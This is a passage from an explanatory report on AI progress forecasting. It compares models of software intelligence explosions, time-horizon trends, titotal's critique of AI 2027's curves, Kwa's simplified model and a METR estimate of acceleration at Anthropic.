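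Whitfill and colleagues apply this to METR's time horizon. If the horizon is a power of effective compute, its growth rate is proportional to the growth rate of compute, so if compute grows half as fast, the horizon does too. They used OpenAI's projections of its compute spending to 2030, in which growth slows from about 2028, and assumed the slower rate would continue. Under these assumptions, AI would reach a one-month horizon at a 50% success rate in 2033 instead of 2029. At an 80% success rate, the slowdown would delay the same horizon by seven years. Later milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown begins.

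One part of the model was tested on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, each of which contains language models of different sizes trained with similar methods. Across about four orders of magnitude of training compute, each tenfold increase made the time horizon roughly 2.8 times as long, and the rate was similar in both families. The gains were somewhat smaller at the highest levels of compute, even after a correction for how the developers balanced model size and data. If this decline is real, delays would be even longer, and a one-week horizon at a 50% success rate would arrive seven years late instead of two.

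This supports the link from training compute to time horizon, but it isn't evidence that experiment compute drives algorithmic progress. Whitfill and colleagues say that other models with the same link would fit equally well. Their assumption that horizons had doubled every seven months since 2019 has also become less secure, because the later analysis described earlier found a doubling time of about half that for models from 2024 and 2025. In a strictly proportional model, compute growth should have doubled as well, but Epoch AI's trend for training compute shows no such increase. The shift towards reinforcement learning that Kokotajlo pointed to might explain the discrepancy.

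An appendix adds human researchers through a Cobb-Douglas function. Halving the growth of compute then lowers the growth of time horizons by about 45% instead of 50%. That calculation appears to give labour the two-thirds share that Ho and Whitfill estimated for compute. If the shares are swapped, and compute grew fivefold a year before the slowdown, the fall is about 47%.

The appendix assumes labour grows 1.6-fold a year, like OpenAI's staff. AI could make effective labour grow much faster. If effective labour grew tenfold a year, halving compute growth would still lower time-horizon growth by about 39%, and by more if labour and compute are complements.

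## What decides the speed of progress after full automation

Suppose AI can do all the work of AI research and the number of chips stays fixed. Research labour can then grow only through better software, which lets a company run more or better AI researchers on the same chips. In the simplest case, doubling software efficiency doubles the labour, so L is proportional to S. Putting this into the research equation, with experiment compute held constant, gives

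growth rate of S = constant × S^α / S^β = constant × S^(α − β)

As before, α is the effect of extra labour on research effort, and β represents diminishing returns. If α is larger than β, growth speeds up as software improves, which is a software intelligence explosion. If α is smaller, growth slows down. Each doubling of S takes 2^(β − α) times as long as the one before.

Forethought's researchers write the condition for an explosion as r > 1, where r = α/β is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research labour doubles. If r is above 1, each doubling of labour improves software by more than enough to double the labour again. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson used this ratio in 2025 to argue that an explosion is plausible, and *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* builds on their work.

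### Estimates of r

Davidson and Houlden began with Epoch AI's analysis of image recognition, in which training efficiency doubled 1.4 times for every doubling of the number of researchers. They then adjusted this figure five times.

| Adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting point: image recognition | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also produces more capable AI researchers | 2.8 |
| Post-training and better tools add further gains | 4 |
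| Experiment compute no longer grows | 3 |
| Researchers can't move on to larger hardware, where easy gains remain | 1.7 |
| Progress before full automation uses up some of the gains | 1.2 |

The first adjustment has the largest effect. A company that doubles its training efficiency can train a better model with the same chips, and Davidson and Houlden estimate that this is as useful as doubling the number of AI researchers twice. Estimates were 1.7 doublings from small machine-learning experiments and 2.5 from studies of human productivity. If the company gained only one doubling, the same adjustments would give 0.6, and progress would slow after full automation.

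The adjustment for experiment compute is also disputable. Davidson and Houlden reduce r by only a quarter, partly because growth in compute has not let companies run more experiments at frontier scale. But elsewhere in the paper they attribute half of software progress to labour. Halving r here to match would lower the final figure to 0.8.

The adjustment for fixed hardware may be too large. It is based on the difference between Epoch AI's doubling time of 9 months for image recognition and Hernandez and Brown's 16 months for matching AlexNet, but the 16-month figure may reflect slow progress for reasons unrelated to hardware.

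Davidson and Houlden use a range of 0.4 to 3.6 around their median of 1.2, which makes an explosion a little more likely than not. Chan and colleagues cite somewhat higher figures from Ho and Whitfill, with central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. Only one of the three 90% intervals lies entirely above 1. Davidson and Eth also co-wrote the paper with Chan, so the two papers aren't independent assessments.

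All these estimates come from years when compute was growing rapidly, so some of the gains attributed to researchers may have depended on more chips. Chan and colleagues expect this to bias estimates of r upwards. They also give reasons why the estimates could be too low, including that most of the data leaves out post-training. A capable researcher may also contribute something that no number of mediocre ones could, in which case better models would add more labour than the equation assumes.

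### Why r alone doesn't give the speed

Chan and colleagues calculate how quickly progress would accelerate if r stayed at its estimated level. Averaging Ho and Whitfill's estimates gives an α of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, so each doubling of software takes 76% as long as the last. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress becomes ten times as fast after about 17 months, when software has improved by a factor of only a few hundred.

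The same r is compatible with a much slower explosion. Davidson and Houlden assume that α is about 0.3, because researchers working in parallel get in each other's way and labour accounts for only half of software progress. If r is still 1.39, β must be about 0.22, and each doubling takes 94% as long as the last. From the same start, progress would take six years to become ten times as fast. Software would first have to improve by a factor of about a trillion, and it might well reach its limits before then.

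An α of 1.40 seems too high for an AI workforce. It implies that doubling the number of researchers overnight would make progress 2.6 times as fast, although extra researchers usually duplicate some of each other's work. Chan and colleagues' calculation also omits experiment compute. If labour makes up only a third of research effort, as Ho and Whitfill estimated for OpenAI, r could be well below 1. On the other hand, the calculation starts from today's pace and omits any immediate speedup when AI takes over the research.

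### Forethought's simulations

That immediate jump is central to Davidson and Houlden's results. They define full automation as 30 copies per researcher, each thinking 30 times as fast, which implies a 900-fold increase in labour. In their simplest calculation, the extra copies speed up software progress by a factor of 30^0.3, or 2.8. The faster thinking, a serial speedup, contributes a larger factor of 30^0.5, or 5.5. Together these make software progress 15 times as fast.

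Surveys of AI researchers gave estimates of 10 to 28. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median of 8, with a range of 2 to 32, because weaker AI systems would already have found many of the easiest improvements.

They also needed an upper limit on software efficiency, since the equation by itself allows it to become infinite. They guessed that training the first fully automated researcher would take about 10²⁸ FLOP, compared with 10²⁴ for a person's learning over 30 years. Allowing for uncertainty, they estimated that efficiency could improve by two to six orders of magnitude before reaching the human level.

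Human learning is itself far from optimal. People spend much of their time on irrelevant material, receive little data for the size of their brains and can't copy knowledge directly from one another. Davidson and Houlden added 4 to 10 orders of magnitude for reasons like these, giving the total of 6 to 16 mentioned earlier. They describe this as guesswork, and nobody has observed efficiency gains anywhere near that large.

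In the simulations, r falls steadily as software improves and reaches zero when software hits its limit. Davidson and Houlden measure progress in years at the recent pace, and assume that half of recent progress came from software and half from compute. Fitting three years of AI progress into one year through software alone therefore takes six years' worth of software progress. About three years separated GPT-2 from the first ChatGPT.

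| AI progress at the recent pace | Chance of fitting into one year | Chance of fitting into four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | about 60% | about 40% |
| At least 10 years | about 20% | about 10% |

A 60% chance of three years of progress in one year does not require a strong explosion, because in the median case the initial jump in speed accounts for the result and the feedback that follows slightly reduces it. With every parameter at its median, software progress starts 8 times as fast as before and peaks only about 16% above that speed. It then slows, because r falls below 1 once software has covered a sixth of the distance to its limit. Software doubles about 26 times in the first year, equivalent to roughly 3.2 years of overall progress. Holding the initial eightfold speed for the whole year would have given four years.

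The speed of progress also depends heavily on how r declines. If r stayed at 1.2 instead of falling, the same starting values would make software infinitely efficient after 11 months. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that a steady decline in r is a very specific assumption, which could be wrong in either direction. Their main conclusions held when they also modeled AI gradually boosting research before full automation.

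### Research taste instead of more researchers

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* treats research effort as the product of research taste and the rate at which a company can run experiments. Once AI has automated coding, adding more coders helps less and less because chips limit the number of experiments. Better taste still speeds up research because it makes each experiment more valuable.

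Let m be the number of times AI's research taste doubles for each doubling of effective compute, E. With physical compute fixed, E rises only through S, so taste grows as S^m and the growth rate of S is proportional to S^(m − β). Better taste alone makes progress accelerate if m is greater than β. This is the earlier condition with taste in place of labour, and m/β corresponds to r.

The model's median values are 0.248 for m and 0.315 for β, so in the median case there is no explosion. Each doubling of taste takes

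2^(β/m − 1) = 2^(0.315/0.248 − 1) ≈ 1.2

times as long as the last, or 20% longer. These are doublings of taste, each of which requires about a 16-fold rise in effective compute. Doublings of software efficiency get only about 5% longer each time.

In the December 2025 results, successive doublings get faster in 38% of simulations. In 17%, they speed up at least as sharply as in AI 2027's model, where each doubling took about 0.7 times as long as the one before. The December model's median r is about 0.8, compared with 1.2 for Davidson and Houlden and about 2 for AI 2027.

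The estimate of m depends on how much research taste varies among people and how quickly AI moves through the human range. The model assumes that a researcher at the 99.9th percentile, 3.1 standard deviations above the median, gets 3.7 times as much value from each experiment as the median researcher. The AI Futures Project estimated how quickly AI moves through the human range from past progress on various other measures.

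Together, the median values imply that a tenfold rise in effective compute improves AI's research taste by about 1.35 standard deviations. An explosion through taste alone would need about 1.7. Redwood Research roughly estimates a gain of one standard deviation in programming and mathematics contests, which would make an explosion less likely if it also applied to taste. No one has measured how fast research taste improves, so the difference between 1.35 and 1.7 is well within the uncertainty.

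The model also has to extrapolate from differences among humans to abilities far beyond any human's. In the model, someone nine standard deviations above the median would choose experiments roughly 50 times as valuable as the median researcher's. One reader of the project's blog who was otherwise fairly sympathetic to the model had no idea whether this was realistic. The project asked 12 people about differences in taste, and their answers fitted the assumed pattern between the median and the top researcher, but those answers can't confirm that the pattern holds for superhuman AI.

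Another reader argued that researchers acquire taste from experiments, and that their taste becomes outdated as research moves into unfamiliar areas. If so, a company couldn't keep improving taste without running more experiments, and a shortage of chips would limit taste as well as coding. The objection seems strongest for new methods that work only at large scale, since earlier experiments wouldn't have prepared anyone to judge them.

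### How long each round takes

When training runs are long, better software takes longer to produce better AI researchers. At the fastest point in Davidson and Houlden's median case, software efficiency doubles about every ten days, far less time than a training run now takes. An AI company would have to either make enough improvements for several doublings between models or train models much faster.

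An AI developer can shorten training by giving up some of the gain in capability. With the same chips, a run half as long uses half as much compute, so software has to become twice as efficient to produce the same model. Davidson and Houlden tested a version in which the length of training must halve whenever the pace of progress doubles. If software efficiency would otherwise have to double five times before the pace doubled, in this version it has to double six times.

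This version gave almost the same odds as the original. The chance of compressing at least ten years of progress into one year rose slightly, from 17% to 19%. This is because retraining slows both acceleration and deceleration, since a company whose progress is slowing has time for longer training runs. But the calculation assumes that training can become as short as necessary.

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, examines what happens if the generation time, meaning the time needed to go once around the feedback loop, can't shrink below some minimum. The usual equations treat improvement as continuous, so they predict infinite capability by a finite date whenever r is above 1. In reality, improvements arrive in rounds. If each round takes at least a month, a company can complete at most 12 in a year, and its capability at the end of the year is finite however much each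 round achieves.

Ord proves that capability can become infinite by a finite date only under two conditions:

- The generation times must add up to a finite total. If the successive rounds take 1, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 of a year, infinitely many fit into two years. If they take 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 of a year, the total grows without limit, so this isn't fast enough.
- The gains must add up to an infinite total. They don't have to get bigger from round to round, and can even shrink if they do so slowly enough.

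Growth can still be faster than exponential without meeting the first condition, and Ord considers this the default. Few if any forecasters expect infinite capability, so his result is useful in practice because it identifies generation time as a separate limit. An explosion could reach the shortest possible training time long before it ran out of better algorithms.

Ord finds it plausible that growth would then speed up while AI shortens the rounds, become exponential again once they can't get any shorter, and finally level off near some ceiling. The exponential phase could still be extremely fast. If a round takes a month and doubles software efficiency, efficiency rises about 4,000-fold a year.

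It is unknown how short training cycles can get. Chan and colleagues point out that a company could keep improving one model through post-training instead of training a new one from scratch, but they found no direct evidence of how far this can go. Ord expects the quickest loops, such as an AI rewriting the software tools around itself in seconds, to run out of improvements soon if the model stays the same. He suggests that governments could require companies to report how long their training cycles take.

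His paper also weakens the case for inferring an explosion from current growth. Monthly gains of 10%, then 20%, then 30% would be faster than exponential growth, but capability would never become infinite if the pattern continued. An r above 1 today is evidence for an explosion, but it doesn't prove that one will last, because measurements over a limited period can't show how the feedback will behave later.

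### More chips

So far, the number of chips has been fixed. If it keeps growing, full automation can greatly speed up progress even when r is below 1. Suppose the human workforce grew as fast as compute before automation, and the company then uses its growing supply of chips for both experiments and AI researchers. Each 1% gain in software leads to a further r%, which leads to r² times the original 1%, and so on. Software progress eventually settles at

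1 / (1 − r)

times its former rate. This is twice as fast if r is 0.5 and five times as fast if r is 0.8, so the threshold at r = 1 is less of a dividing line than it looks. The difference between an r of 0.8 and one of 1.2 still matters for how long the acceleration lasts, but in both cases progress could be several times as fast for years.

This helps explain why many of the AI Futures Project's simulations reach superintelligence quickly without an explosion through taste. Their model includes growth in compute, and coding automation also contributes a little. The chance of a takeoff as fast as AI 2027's median is 38%, which is coincidentally the same as the share of runs in which taste doublings accelerate.

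The model leaves out AI's contribution to designing and producing chips. Lifland thought that automating hardware research, chip production and the wider economy could make a substantial difference even within a year. Partly for this reason, he put the chance of going from automated coding to superintelligence in under three years at 60%, compared with the model's 43%. He put the chance of doing so in under one year at 30%, compared with the model's 26%.

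The smaller change for one-year takeoffs makes sense because factories are slow to build and equip. Ord describes a thought experiment by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff in which AI researchers take over the work of improving computers. If the first doubling of computer speed takes two years, the researchers then think twice as fast, so the second doubling takes one year, the third takes half a year, and computers become infinitely fast after four years. The example unrealistically assumes that each doubling needs the same amount of thought and that a new generation of chips can go into production as soon as someone has designed it.

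Cunningham and colleagues add an economic loop, in which better AI earns more revenue, which pays for more chips and data, which improve AI again. The strengths of the software and economic loops add together, so the combination can be self-sustaining even if the software loop alone isn't. A single company can benefit long before AI has much effect on the whole economy, though it still has to wait for factories to make its chips. Chan and colleagues cite a result by Davidson and three economists that automating both software and hardware research fast enough could, in principle, cause an explosion even if some tasks remained hard to automate.

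### Measuring the feedback before full automation

Waiting for full automation isn't the only way to test whether progress could sustain its own acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues multiply three quantities, and acceleration is self-sustaining if the product is above 1:

- the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort,
- the proportional gain in research effort from one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index,
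- the number of points gained when the natural logarithm of S rises by one.

They estimate the first at 1 and the third at 6.5, or 15 points for a tenfold gain. The second must therefore be at least 1/6.5, or about 15% more research effort per point.

Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when AI had no clear benefit for coders. Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold uplift. That is about 9% per point, compounded over the 16 points, so Cunningham and colleagues conclude that progress isn't yet self-sustaining. They expect the gain per point to keep rising as models become more useful for research.

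Their conclusion depends heavily on how fast software has improved. If efficiency has grown tenfold a year instead of threefold, as Ho guesses, the first quantity is 2.1 and the required gain is only about 7% a point, so a fourfold uplift would be enough. But the staff were describing Mythos Preview, not Opus 4.8, and with Greenblatt's estimate of 1.55, research effort rose by less than 3% a point, below both thresholds. The conclusion therefore still seems right for early 2026, though by a smaller margin if software is improving at Ho's rate.

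A value above 1 could also be temporary. Suppose training has two stages that use equal compute, and AI can improve only one. Even if AI makes that stage a thousand times more efficient, training as a whole becomes only about twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues call these temporary periods growth spurts. They expect them mainly where results are easy to check, for example when AI makes existing code run faster, and less often in the design of new kinds of models.

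An experiment by METR supports this. AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. They found the first improvements cheaply, but their progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars per run. Human experts cost about $2,500 for each 1% of speedup, and their returns diminished much more slowly. The experiment covered only one task, and better agents might get further before stalling.

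Even lasting acceleration in AI research might not extend to other work. Cunningham and colleagues separate the narrow capabilities needed to improve algorithms from the broad ones that matter to the economy. The narrow capabilities could accelerate gains in software efficiency while a lack of suitable data held back the broad ones. Ord likewise doubts that unlimited effective compute would be enough, with present methods, for tasks where the quality of an answer can't be checked automatically. If progress is limited in these ways, a model that forecasts superintelligence from E alone would give too early a date for AI that surpasses people at everything, even if it correctly predicted the speed of AI research.

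## How far forecasts move when definitions and parameters change

Changing one input can move a forecast by a few months or by two decades. Each row of the table changes one assumption and keeps the rest fixed, except one row, which replaces a whole model. The sizes of these shifts are worth comparing, but adding them would be meaningless because they come from different models, forecasters and milestones.

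| Assumption | Change | Forecast | Shift in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much easier each doubling of the time horizon gets | Kwa's test of the AI Futures Project's model | Automated coder: 2028 → 2049 | 21 later |
| Shape of the time-horizon trend, with Kokotajlo's other inputs | Faster than exponential → exponential | Automated coder: 2029 → 2034 | 5 later |
| Doubling time of the horizon, if the trend is exponential | 5.5 → 4 months | Automated coder: 2034 → 2030 | 4 earlier |
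| Horizon required for automated coding (worked example) | 3 working years → 1 | Wait: 32 → 30 months | 0.2 earlier |
| Coding uplift at the threshold | 20 → 32 | Wait: 21 → 25 months | 0.3 later |
| Doubling time of (uplift − 1) | 5 → 3.5 months | Wait: 21 → 15 months | 0.5 earlier |
| Present coding uplift | 2 → 1.2 | Wait: 21 → 33 months | 1 later |
| Whole model | AI 2027's → December 2025 | Superhuman coder: January 2027 → December 2031 | 5 later |
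| Diminishing returns (β) in Kwa's model | Range of 0.3 to 1 → 0.9 | 99% of research tasks: 2032 → 2034 | About 2 later |
| Slowness of automation (1/v) in Kwa's model | Range of 1.5 to 4.2 → 3.6 | 99% of research tasks: 2032 → 2036 | About 3.5 later |
| Milestone, with Lifland's inputs | Automated coder → superhuman coder | Late 2030 → 2032 | 1 to 2 later |
| Milestone, in Kokotajlo's August 2026 forecast | Automated coder → superhuman AI researcher | November 2027 → end of 2028 | About 1 later |

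### The shape of the time-horizon trend

The 21-year shift that Kwa reported for METR comes from changing r, the ratio of the effective compute needed for one doubling of the time horizon to that needed for the previous doubling. In December 2025, Lifland's median for r was 0.92. When r is 1, growth is exponential.

Suppose AI can now do one-hour tasks and automated coding requires a time horizon of 125 working years, which was roughly Lifland's requirement at the time. Reaching that horizon takes about 18 doublings. If the first doubling takes 5.5 months and effective compute grows steadily, AI reaches it in 8.2 years if every doubling takes equally long, in 7.6 years if each takes 0.99 times as long as the one before, and in 4.4 years if each takes 0.92 times as long.

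The full model magnifies these differences. In the discussion of *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, one of the model's developers reported that raising the ratio to 0.99 moved the forecast for automated coding to January 2040, several years later than the simple calculation suggests. Slower growth in compute probably explains much of the extra delay. In the model, compute grows more slowly after about 2030, so each doubling still needed to reach the threshold takes longer.

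Kokotajlo found a smaller effect with his own inputs. Assuming an exponential trend moved his forecast for automated coding from 2029 to 2034, but combining that assumption with the recent doubling time of about 4 months brought it back to 2030. But he wasn't sure he should hold his other inputs fixed, because someone who thinks the trend is exponential has a different idea of what a long horizon means and might also choose a different threshold.

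### titotal's critique of the AI 2027 curves

AI 2027's timelines model already depended on this ratio. In June 2025 titotal, in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, went through its code and equations. titotal is a blogger and computational physicist. The model's main forecasters, Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic, had put a probability of 40% to 45% on a curve in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. If the first doubling takes T₀ and each later one is shorter by a fraction α, the horizon becomes infinite after

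T₀ / α

With the model's values of 4.5 months and α = 0.1, this happens after 45 months. It would take 90 months if α were 0.05 and 30 months if α were 0.15, but all the original model's simulations of this curve used the same value of α.

Neither the starting horizon nor the required one appears in the formula. AI could start with a horizon of a nanosecond and need one of a trillion years, and the curve would still reach it before the end of 2029. A Reddit user ran a similar test, changing the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The model's most likely date for a superhuman coder was still in 2026, and its median was 2035.

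titotal also fitted two curves to METR's 11 data points, each with three adjustable parameters. One was the AI 2027 type of curve, and the other sped up more gently. They matched the past about equally well, but by 2030 one gave an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. To make the same point more broadly, titotal drew six curves, without endorsing any of them, and noted when each would reach the horizons that Jurkovic and Lifland required for a superhuman coder.

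| Assumption about the trend | Reaches 1.5 months (Jurkovic) | Reaches 10 years (Lifland) |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 20% less time than the last | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
| AI 2027's curve, with Jurkovic's median inputs | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 |
| Exponential at the 2024–2025 rate | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
| Gentle acceleration, fitted to all the data | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
| Exponential at METR's long-term rate | 2031 | 2035 |
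| Progress levels off at 10 hours | Never | Never |

The two requirements differ by a factor of 80. This does not visibly change the date on the steepest curve, but it changes the date by four years on METR's long-term trend. A forecaster who is confident of very fast growth therefore doesn't need to specify the threshold precisely. The two steepest curves now look too fast, because in August 2026 the AI Futures Project still expected automated coding to be more than a year away.

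*Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* (December 2025) argues that the nanosecond example changes one input but leaves fixed another that should change with it. If doublings get easier as AI becomes more capable, an AI with a much shorter horizon should also have a much longer first doubling time. This is a good answer to the example, but it doesn't help with choosing α. Lifland chose it largely from his experience as a programmer. He felt that a four-month project needs much more planning and error correction than a one-month project, and that the difference between four-hour and one-hour tasks is smaller. By his own estimates, the model's curve speeds up too early.

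The forecasters accepted some of the other criticisms and paid titotal $500. The most consequential mistake was in how the code interpolated AI's speedup of research between the present (1.1) and the superhuman coder (8.5). It interpolated the whole speedup on a logarithmic scale, so progress was 3.06 times as fast at the halfway point. Lifland had meant to interpolate only the part above 1 this way, which gives 1.87. The mistake also implied that AI had slowed research before 2025, which is how titotal noticed something was wrong.

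Correcting it moved the median for a superhuman coder by nine months. Combined with some of the forecasters' own fixes and others suggested by another critic, Peter Johnson, the correction moved the median from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%.

The forecasters kept the disputed curve and wrote that they should have given faster-than-exponential growth a probability above their original 45%. titotal seems right that 11 data points are too few to determine the shape of the trend. But the uncertainty means the date could be earlier or later, so it doesn't by itself support a late one.

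### Thresholds and starting values

In April 2026, Kokotajlo and colleagues made their forecasts for automated coding about a year and a half earlier. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Kokotajlo shortened the current doubling time and lowered the required horizon, as described earlier. Lifland changed only the doubling time, from 5.5 months to 4.5.

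The shorter doubling time probably mattered much more than the lower requirement. If the horizon starts at one hour, the first doubling takes 4 months and each later one takes 8% less time, AI reaches a three-year horizon in about 32 months and a one-year horizon in about 30. Lowering the requirement from three years to one therefore brings the date forward by only about two and a half months, or six if growth is exponential. Shortening the initial doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 brings it forward by about a year, or a year and a half if growth is exponential. Lifland's forecast also moved about as far as Kokotajlo's, although only Kokotajlo had lowered his requirement.

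Forecasts that extrapolate coding uplift depend even less on the threshold. With the inputs Lifland and colleagues give for Kokotajlo, raising the threshold from 20 to 32 lengthens the wait for automated coding from 21 months to 25. The threshold would have to be about 100 to delay automated coding by a year. Shortening the doubling time from 5 months to 3.5 reduces the wait to 15 months, and making both changes gives 17 months.

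The forecast depends more on the present level of uplift than on the threshold. If uplift in August 2026 was 1.2, the higher figure from METR's second developer trial, the wait to reach the threshold is 33 months. If it was 4, the average in Anthropic's survey, the wait is 13 months. The trial's figure is probably too low for 2026, so 33 months is likely too long. Still, measuring present uplift better would narrow the forecast more than further debate about whether the threshold is 20 or 32.

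These calculations change one input at a time, but the same evidence often affects several. A survey that overestimates current uplift might also overestimate how quickly uplift has grown, and both errors would make the forecast date earlier.

### A revised model and a simpler one

The December 2025 model's forecast is five years later than that of AI 2027's model. Weaker help from early AI accounts for about two of those years, and the three other changes described earlier account for about one year each. These figures are approximate because the changes interact. For example, slower growth in compute matters more in a model where research needs compute for experiments.

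Only about 0.6 years of this delay came from observing AI progress, as horizons at 80% success grew more slowly than the forecasters had expected. Most of the rest came from corrected mistakes, new equations and lower projections of inputs. The size of the delay also depends on which older version is used for comparison. With an exponential trend, AI 2027's model gave September 2028 instead of January 2027, which shortens the delay to three and a quarter years.

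The new model gave only a 9% chance of a superhuman coder before the old model's median date. The old model's range covered uncertainty about the inputs but not the chance that the equations were wrong, so treating it as a full account of the uncertainty would have been badly misleading. Lifland had informally allowed for errors in the equations. In April 2025 his own median was 2030, while the two versions of the model gave 2027 and 2028.

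Kwa built a simplified model to test whether the detail in the AI Futures Project's model is necessary. His model has 8 parameters instead of 33 and doesn't use time horizons. Its median date for automating 99% of AI research tasks is in 2032. In most simulations, research output by 2035 is 300 to 3,000 times its starting level, even though AI never does all of the work. Kwa concludes that the larger model's results are fairly robust to simplification, but the two models aren't independent, because he based his parameter ranges partly on other forecasters' models.

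His sensitivity analysis fixes one parameter and lets the others vary over their ranges. The two parameters that matter most are 1/v, which determines how far effective compute has to rise, and β, which represents diminishing returns. Raising 1/v from 3 to 3.6 makes the increase in effective compute needed to go from 50% to 99% automation about 16 times as large. The median date stays before 2036 unless 1/v is above 3.6, and a β of 0.9 delays it only to 2034.

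Changing labour's share of research effort makes little difference to the forecast because labour and compute grow at similar rates. Kwa assumes that human staff double every year until 2029, and automation adds to this growth by letting people concentrate on fewer tasks. If AI can do 40% of research tasks, 1/v is 3 and effective compute grows 13-fold a year, then labour per remaining task grows about 2.8-fold a year and compute grows 2.6-fold.

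If the exponents on labour and compute add up to 0.9, research effort grows 2.38-fold a year when labour's share is 12% and 2.42-fold when it is 35%, the two ends of Kwa's range. The share would matter more if one input stopped growing. With compute fixed, a labour share of 35% would give almost three times as much growth in research effort, on a logarithmic scale, as a share of 12%.

Kwa also thinks any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless progress stalls or somebody deliberately slows it. That seems too strong. His model gives later dates if β and 1/v are both high, and both values could still fall within his ranges. The model has no separate term for research taste, which a superhuman AI researcher needs. He built it in about 15 hours and says he doesn't put much weight on the exact dates. He also can't test it against the past, because AI did very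 little of the research before 2025.

### Where the clock starts

A forecaster can give an earlier date by choosing an easier milestone. With Lifland's inputs, the December 2025 model had a median of late 2030 for an automated coder and 2032 for a superhuman coder, which also has to be much faster and cheaper. Comparing the new model's date for an automated coder with the old model's date for a superhuman coder would understate the delay between the two forecasts by a year or more.

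The measured length of takeoff also depends on the milestone it is counted from. In December 2025, Kokotajlo's medians were 2030 for automated coding and 2031 for automated research, and he expected superintelligence about a year and a half after automated coding. Counting from automated research instead would give roughly half a year, though the difference between two medians isn't exactly the median difference. Two people who expect the same events on the same dates could therefore report takeoffs of 18 months and six months.

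Lifland's adjustments to the model delayed one milestone and brought another forward, so comparing forecasts on a single milestone can be misleading. In January 2026 he put automated coding about a year and a half later than the model did, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes and data shortages. But he put top-expert-dominating AI, which matches the best people at virtually all cognitive tasks, a year and a half earlier than the model did, because the model leaves out automation of hardware research and the wider economy. His adjustments shortened the gap between the two milestones from about five and a half years to about two and a half.

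Assumptions about timelines can also affect how long takeoff lasts. Kwa noticed that raising the time-horizon ratio from 0.90 to 1 lengthened takeoff, the period from automated coding to superintelligence, from 2.7 years to more than 4. One of the developers suspected that takeoff was slower because it started later, and tested this by delaying automated coding in another way. A ratio of 0.99 delayed automated coding to January 2040, and a present doubling time of 9.5 months delayed it to December 2039. Takeoff took four years and two months in both cases. Later takeoffs are most likely slower because compute grows more slowly by then, though a higher threshold also makes the automation curve less steep.

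In August 2026 the AI Futures Project changed its model in a way that lengthened the predicted takeoff. Better software improved AI immediately in the earlier version, but in the new one the company has to train an AI model first. Brendan Halstead, one of the forecasters, made further adjustments outside the model. He gave a 25% chance that unknown delays would prevent a takeoff shorter than six months. He also capped takeoff at two, five or ten years in three quarters of his simulations, to allow for faster chip production.

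### Disagreements about words and about the world

Some apparent changes in forecasts come from comparing different statistics. When the AI Futures Project published AI 2027, its forecasters considered 2027 the single most likely year for AGI, but their medians were later because they also thought it might take much longer. Several newspapers then compared 2027 with the output of the December model, according to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026). Some also mistook results based on Lifland's inputs for Kokotajlo's view. Kokotajlo's median for AI that matches top experts did move later, from 2028 to December 2030, but by less than the comparison implied.

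The forecasters had also been unclear about whether their forecasts allowed for slowdowns with non-technical causes, such as government intervention. Their documentation implied that they did, but in practice the forecasters hadn't thought much about it, and some had explicitly assumed there would be no such slowdowns. In August 2026 they agreed to forecast what happens if AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. People who agree on that forecast can still expect different dates if they disagree about whether governments will intervene.

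Part of the argument over infinite time horizons is also about definitions. titotal takes an infinite horizon to mean that AI can do a task that would take a person infinitely long. The forecasters mean that AI does at least as well as people at tasks of every length, without taking more time or more than its share of compute. Lifland illustrates this with human coders sped up 100 times. If a coder has a 2% chance of completing a task on each attempt and can recognise success, the chance of completing it within 100 attempts is 87%. By the forecasters' definition, such coders could have an infinite 80% horizon even though they would still be unable to do some tasks.

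Agreeing on that definition wouldn't settle the date of automated coding. Forecasters would still disagree about whether the next ten horizon doublings will take less effective compute than the last ten, which is an empirical question. The values of β and v and the present level of uplift are empirical questions too. Researchers can measure uplift repeatedly to see how fast it rises, but they can't yet observe how hard it is to go from a one-month horizon to a one-year horizon.

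Even comparing a forecast with events involves a choice of definition, such as how to average the results. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared measured progress with the scenario's numerical predictions. Progress was 58% to 66% of the scenario's pace when averaged over categories of prediction, and 75% to 84% when averaged over individual predictions. They preferred the first method and settled on 65%, then revised this to about 75% in July as more data came in. The scenario's automated coder would arrive in early 2028 at 60% of the scenario's pace, and in mid-2027 at 75%.

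In their August 2026 forecasts, the three forecasters disagreed most about how late automated coding might arrive. All three gave it a 10% chance of arriving by mid-2027, give or take a few weeks. But Kokotajlo was 90% confident that it would arrive by April 2030, Halstead by January 2050 and Lifland by October 2070. They used the same milestone and largely the same equations, so most of this gap reflects different views about how likely progress is to stall.

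## How the models compare with the acceleration measured in 2026

In November 2026 METR published an estimate of how much faster Anthropic was improving its models than before. Forecasters could compare the estimate with their own models' predictions, and most had expected considerably less acceleration.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

A METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. The team interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). It also saw separate figures for different stages of training and Anthropic's forecasts for a future model. It did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building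 AI*, 2026).

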